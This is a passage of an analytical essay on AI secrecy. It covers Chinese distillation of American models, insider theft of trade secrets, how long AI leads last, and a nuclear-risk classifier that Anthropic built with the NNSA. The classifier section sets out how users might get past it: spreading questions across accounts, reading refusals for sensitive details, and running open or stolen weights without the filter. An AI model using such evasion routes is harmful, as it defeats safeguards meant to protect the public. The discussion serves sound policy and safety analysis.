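Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has complained that rivals do this without permission. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns.

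Those totals come from the company that says it was wronged, and they do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Teaching a model a narrow skill may also take far fewer exchanges. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. A limit on the number of questions per customer would not have prevented that project.

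In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the stronger claim that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies may have secret evidence for this, but some of what they published is inconsistent. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was publicly available until after that period. Those models also cannot have helped to train DeepSeek's original R1, released in January 2025.

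People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, data and model design. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. The method cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it does not remove the need for computing power.

Recent delays suggest that distillation matters to some developers. Z.AI missed its November target for a flagship model partly because American safeguards had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Another said that Moonshot had also slowed down, and had started distilling models from Google and Meta when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Nuclear suppliers tell each other about refused exports to stop buyers from going to another supplier, and the security agencies have recommended that AI companies share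 information about suspicious customers.

They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could make stolen training data less useful, but customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that American export controls did not cover distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but the government had not blacklisted any company over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

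Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique and say they are open to acting against real intellectual property theft. American companies are also awkwardly placed to complain. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its own models. The settlement weakens Anthropic's claim to have been treated unfairly, but it does not affect whether the copying endangers American security.

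### How long AI secrets last

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had started uploading files in May 2022, and moved more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while developing ties with Chinese technology companies. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023.

The files Ding took described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, so his case is an example of an insider taking written know-how, not model weights. Like Khan, he had legitimate access to much of what he took, and his employer found out too late to get it back.

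Researchers can also legally take their experience elsewhere. California, where several leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, in 2025. A company can sue if a departing researcher takes files, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it accused a former engineer of copying secrets before joining OpenAI. But it cannot easily stop researchers from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

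China has tried to limit contact instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they might reveal confidential information. Such advice may protect some secrets, but it also keeps researchers away from conferences where they could learn from others.

The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough upper limit on how long secrecy can delay a competitor. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That is much shorter than the two or three years that Union Carbide's analysts estimated for American centrifuge know-how.

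The seven-month lag does not directly measure how long secrets last, because Chinese developers may have caught up through their own research, published papers or distillation. The estimate also compares only released models, so it misses any lead American companies have in unreleased ones. Analysts quoted by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* expect the lag to grow in the near term. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to reach a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing.

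Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects safeguards against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on the large training runs for new models. If he is right, a lead that depends on access to chips may last longer than one that depends on secrets.

### Asking an AI model about nuclear weapons

AI models can also pass on nuclear knowledge. A model trained on much of the open literature can summarise scattered papers and suggest why an experiment failed. Unlike the committee in the Nth Country Experiment, it can point out that a user's question is mistaken. This might replace some of the help a novice would need from an expert, though it would not supply fissile material or practice in handling it.

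A company has trouble finding out how much its model could help with nuclear weapons work, because the people who can judge the answers are bound by secrecy. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear weapons stockpile. Nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty testing for it alone, according to a company statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

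The NNSA spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude and used the results to develop a list of warning signs. Anthropic then built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning ones. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested it on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations, and the NNSA checked the classifier's judgments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

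In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had been right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary testing. The company had already started using it on real conversations and said early results were good. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), this first use covered only a limited share of Claude's traffic.

The classifier's 96 per cent accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its warnings would be in practice, because dangerous conversations are presumably very rare. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were dangerous, and the classifier labelled 96 per cent of each kind correctly, it would catch 96 dangerous conversations but also flag about 40,000 harmless ones. The real rate of false alarms could be much lower, since the 96 per cent figure reflects both false alarms and missed dangerous conversations.

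Invented prompts may also be easier to judge than questions from someone hiding their purpose. A student of reactor physics and a member of a secret programme could ask the same thing, and the programme member might spread the questions over several accounts. If the system blocks an answer, a knowledgeable user could learn from the refusal which detail is sensitive. American officials avoid commenting on published weapon designs for the same reason.

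Anthropic said it would share its approach with other leading companies through an industry body. Even if they all adopted it, they could apply it only to models on their own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can run it without the classifier.

### Whether to guard AI like weapons research

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories should protect their weights and research methods far more strictly, because a rival state could otherwise steal the results of years of work. He cited an example from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on their own faulty measurement and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German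 programme, but the episode shows that withholding one result can matter when a rival is about to make a choice that could set its programme back.

Supporters of controls do not need secrecy to last for decades. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, calls for Congress to pass a bill against model theft and for sanctions on Chinese laboratories that distil American models. She argues that this would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Her argument depends on how American companies would use the extra months, since a delay does not improve safety if they use it only to build stronger models.

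Opponents argue that secrecy cannot work for a technology so many people already understand. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and American law cannot stop anyone abroad from downloading them. Kemp made a similar argument about centrifuges, but inspectors have years to find a centrifuge plant, whereas someone who downloads a model can use it the same day, leaving little time to respond.

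Publishing model weights also has benefits that publishing a nuclear weapon design does not. Independent researchers need access to weights to study how a model works internally and to check a company's claims about its safety. Companies, hospitals and universities can run an open model without sending private data to its developer. If researchers had to work in isolated compartments, as weapon designers often do, they might miss mistakes that colleagues would have noticed.

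Strict protection for unreleased weights avoids many of these drawbacks, because a company that does not plan to publish its weights loses little by guarding them better. Controls on methods and people would be harder to justify, because they would restrict conversations among thousands of researchers, and rivals would still learn some of the protected ideas by hiring people who knew them or by discovering them independently.
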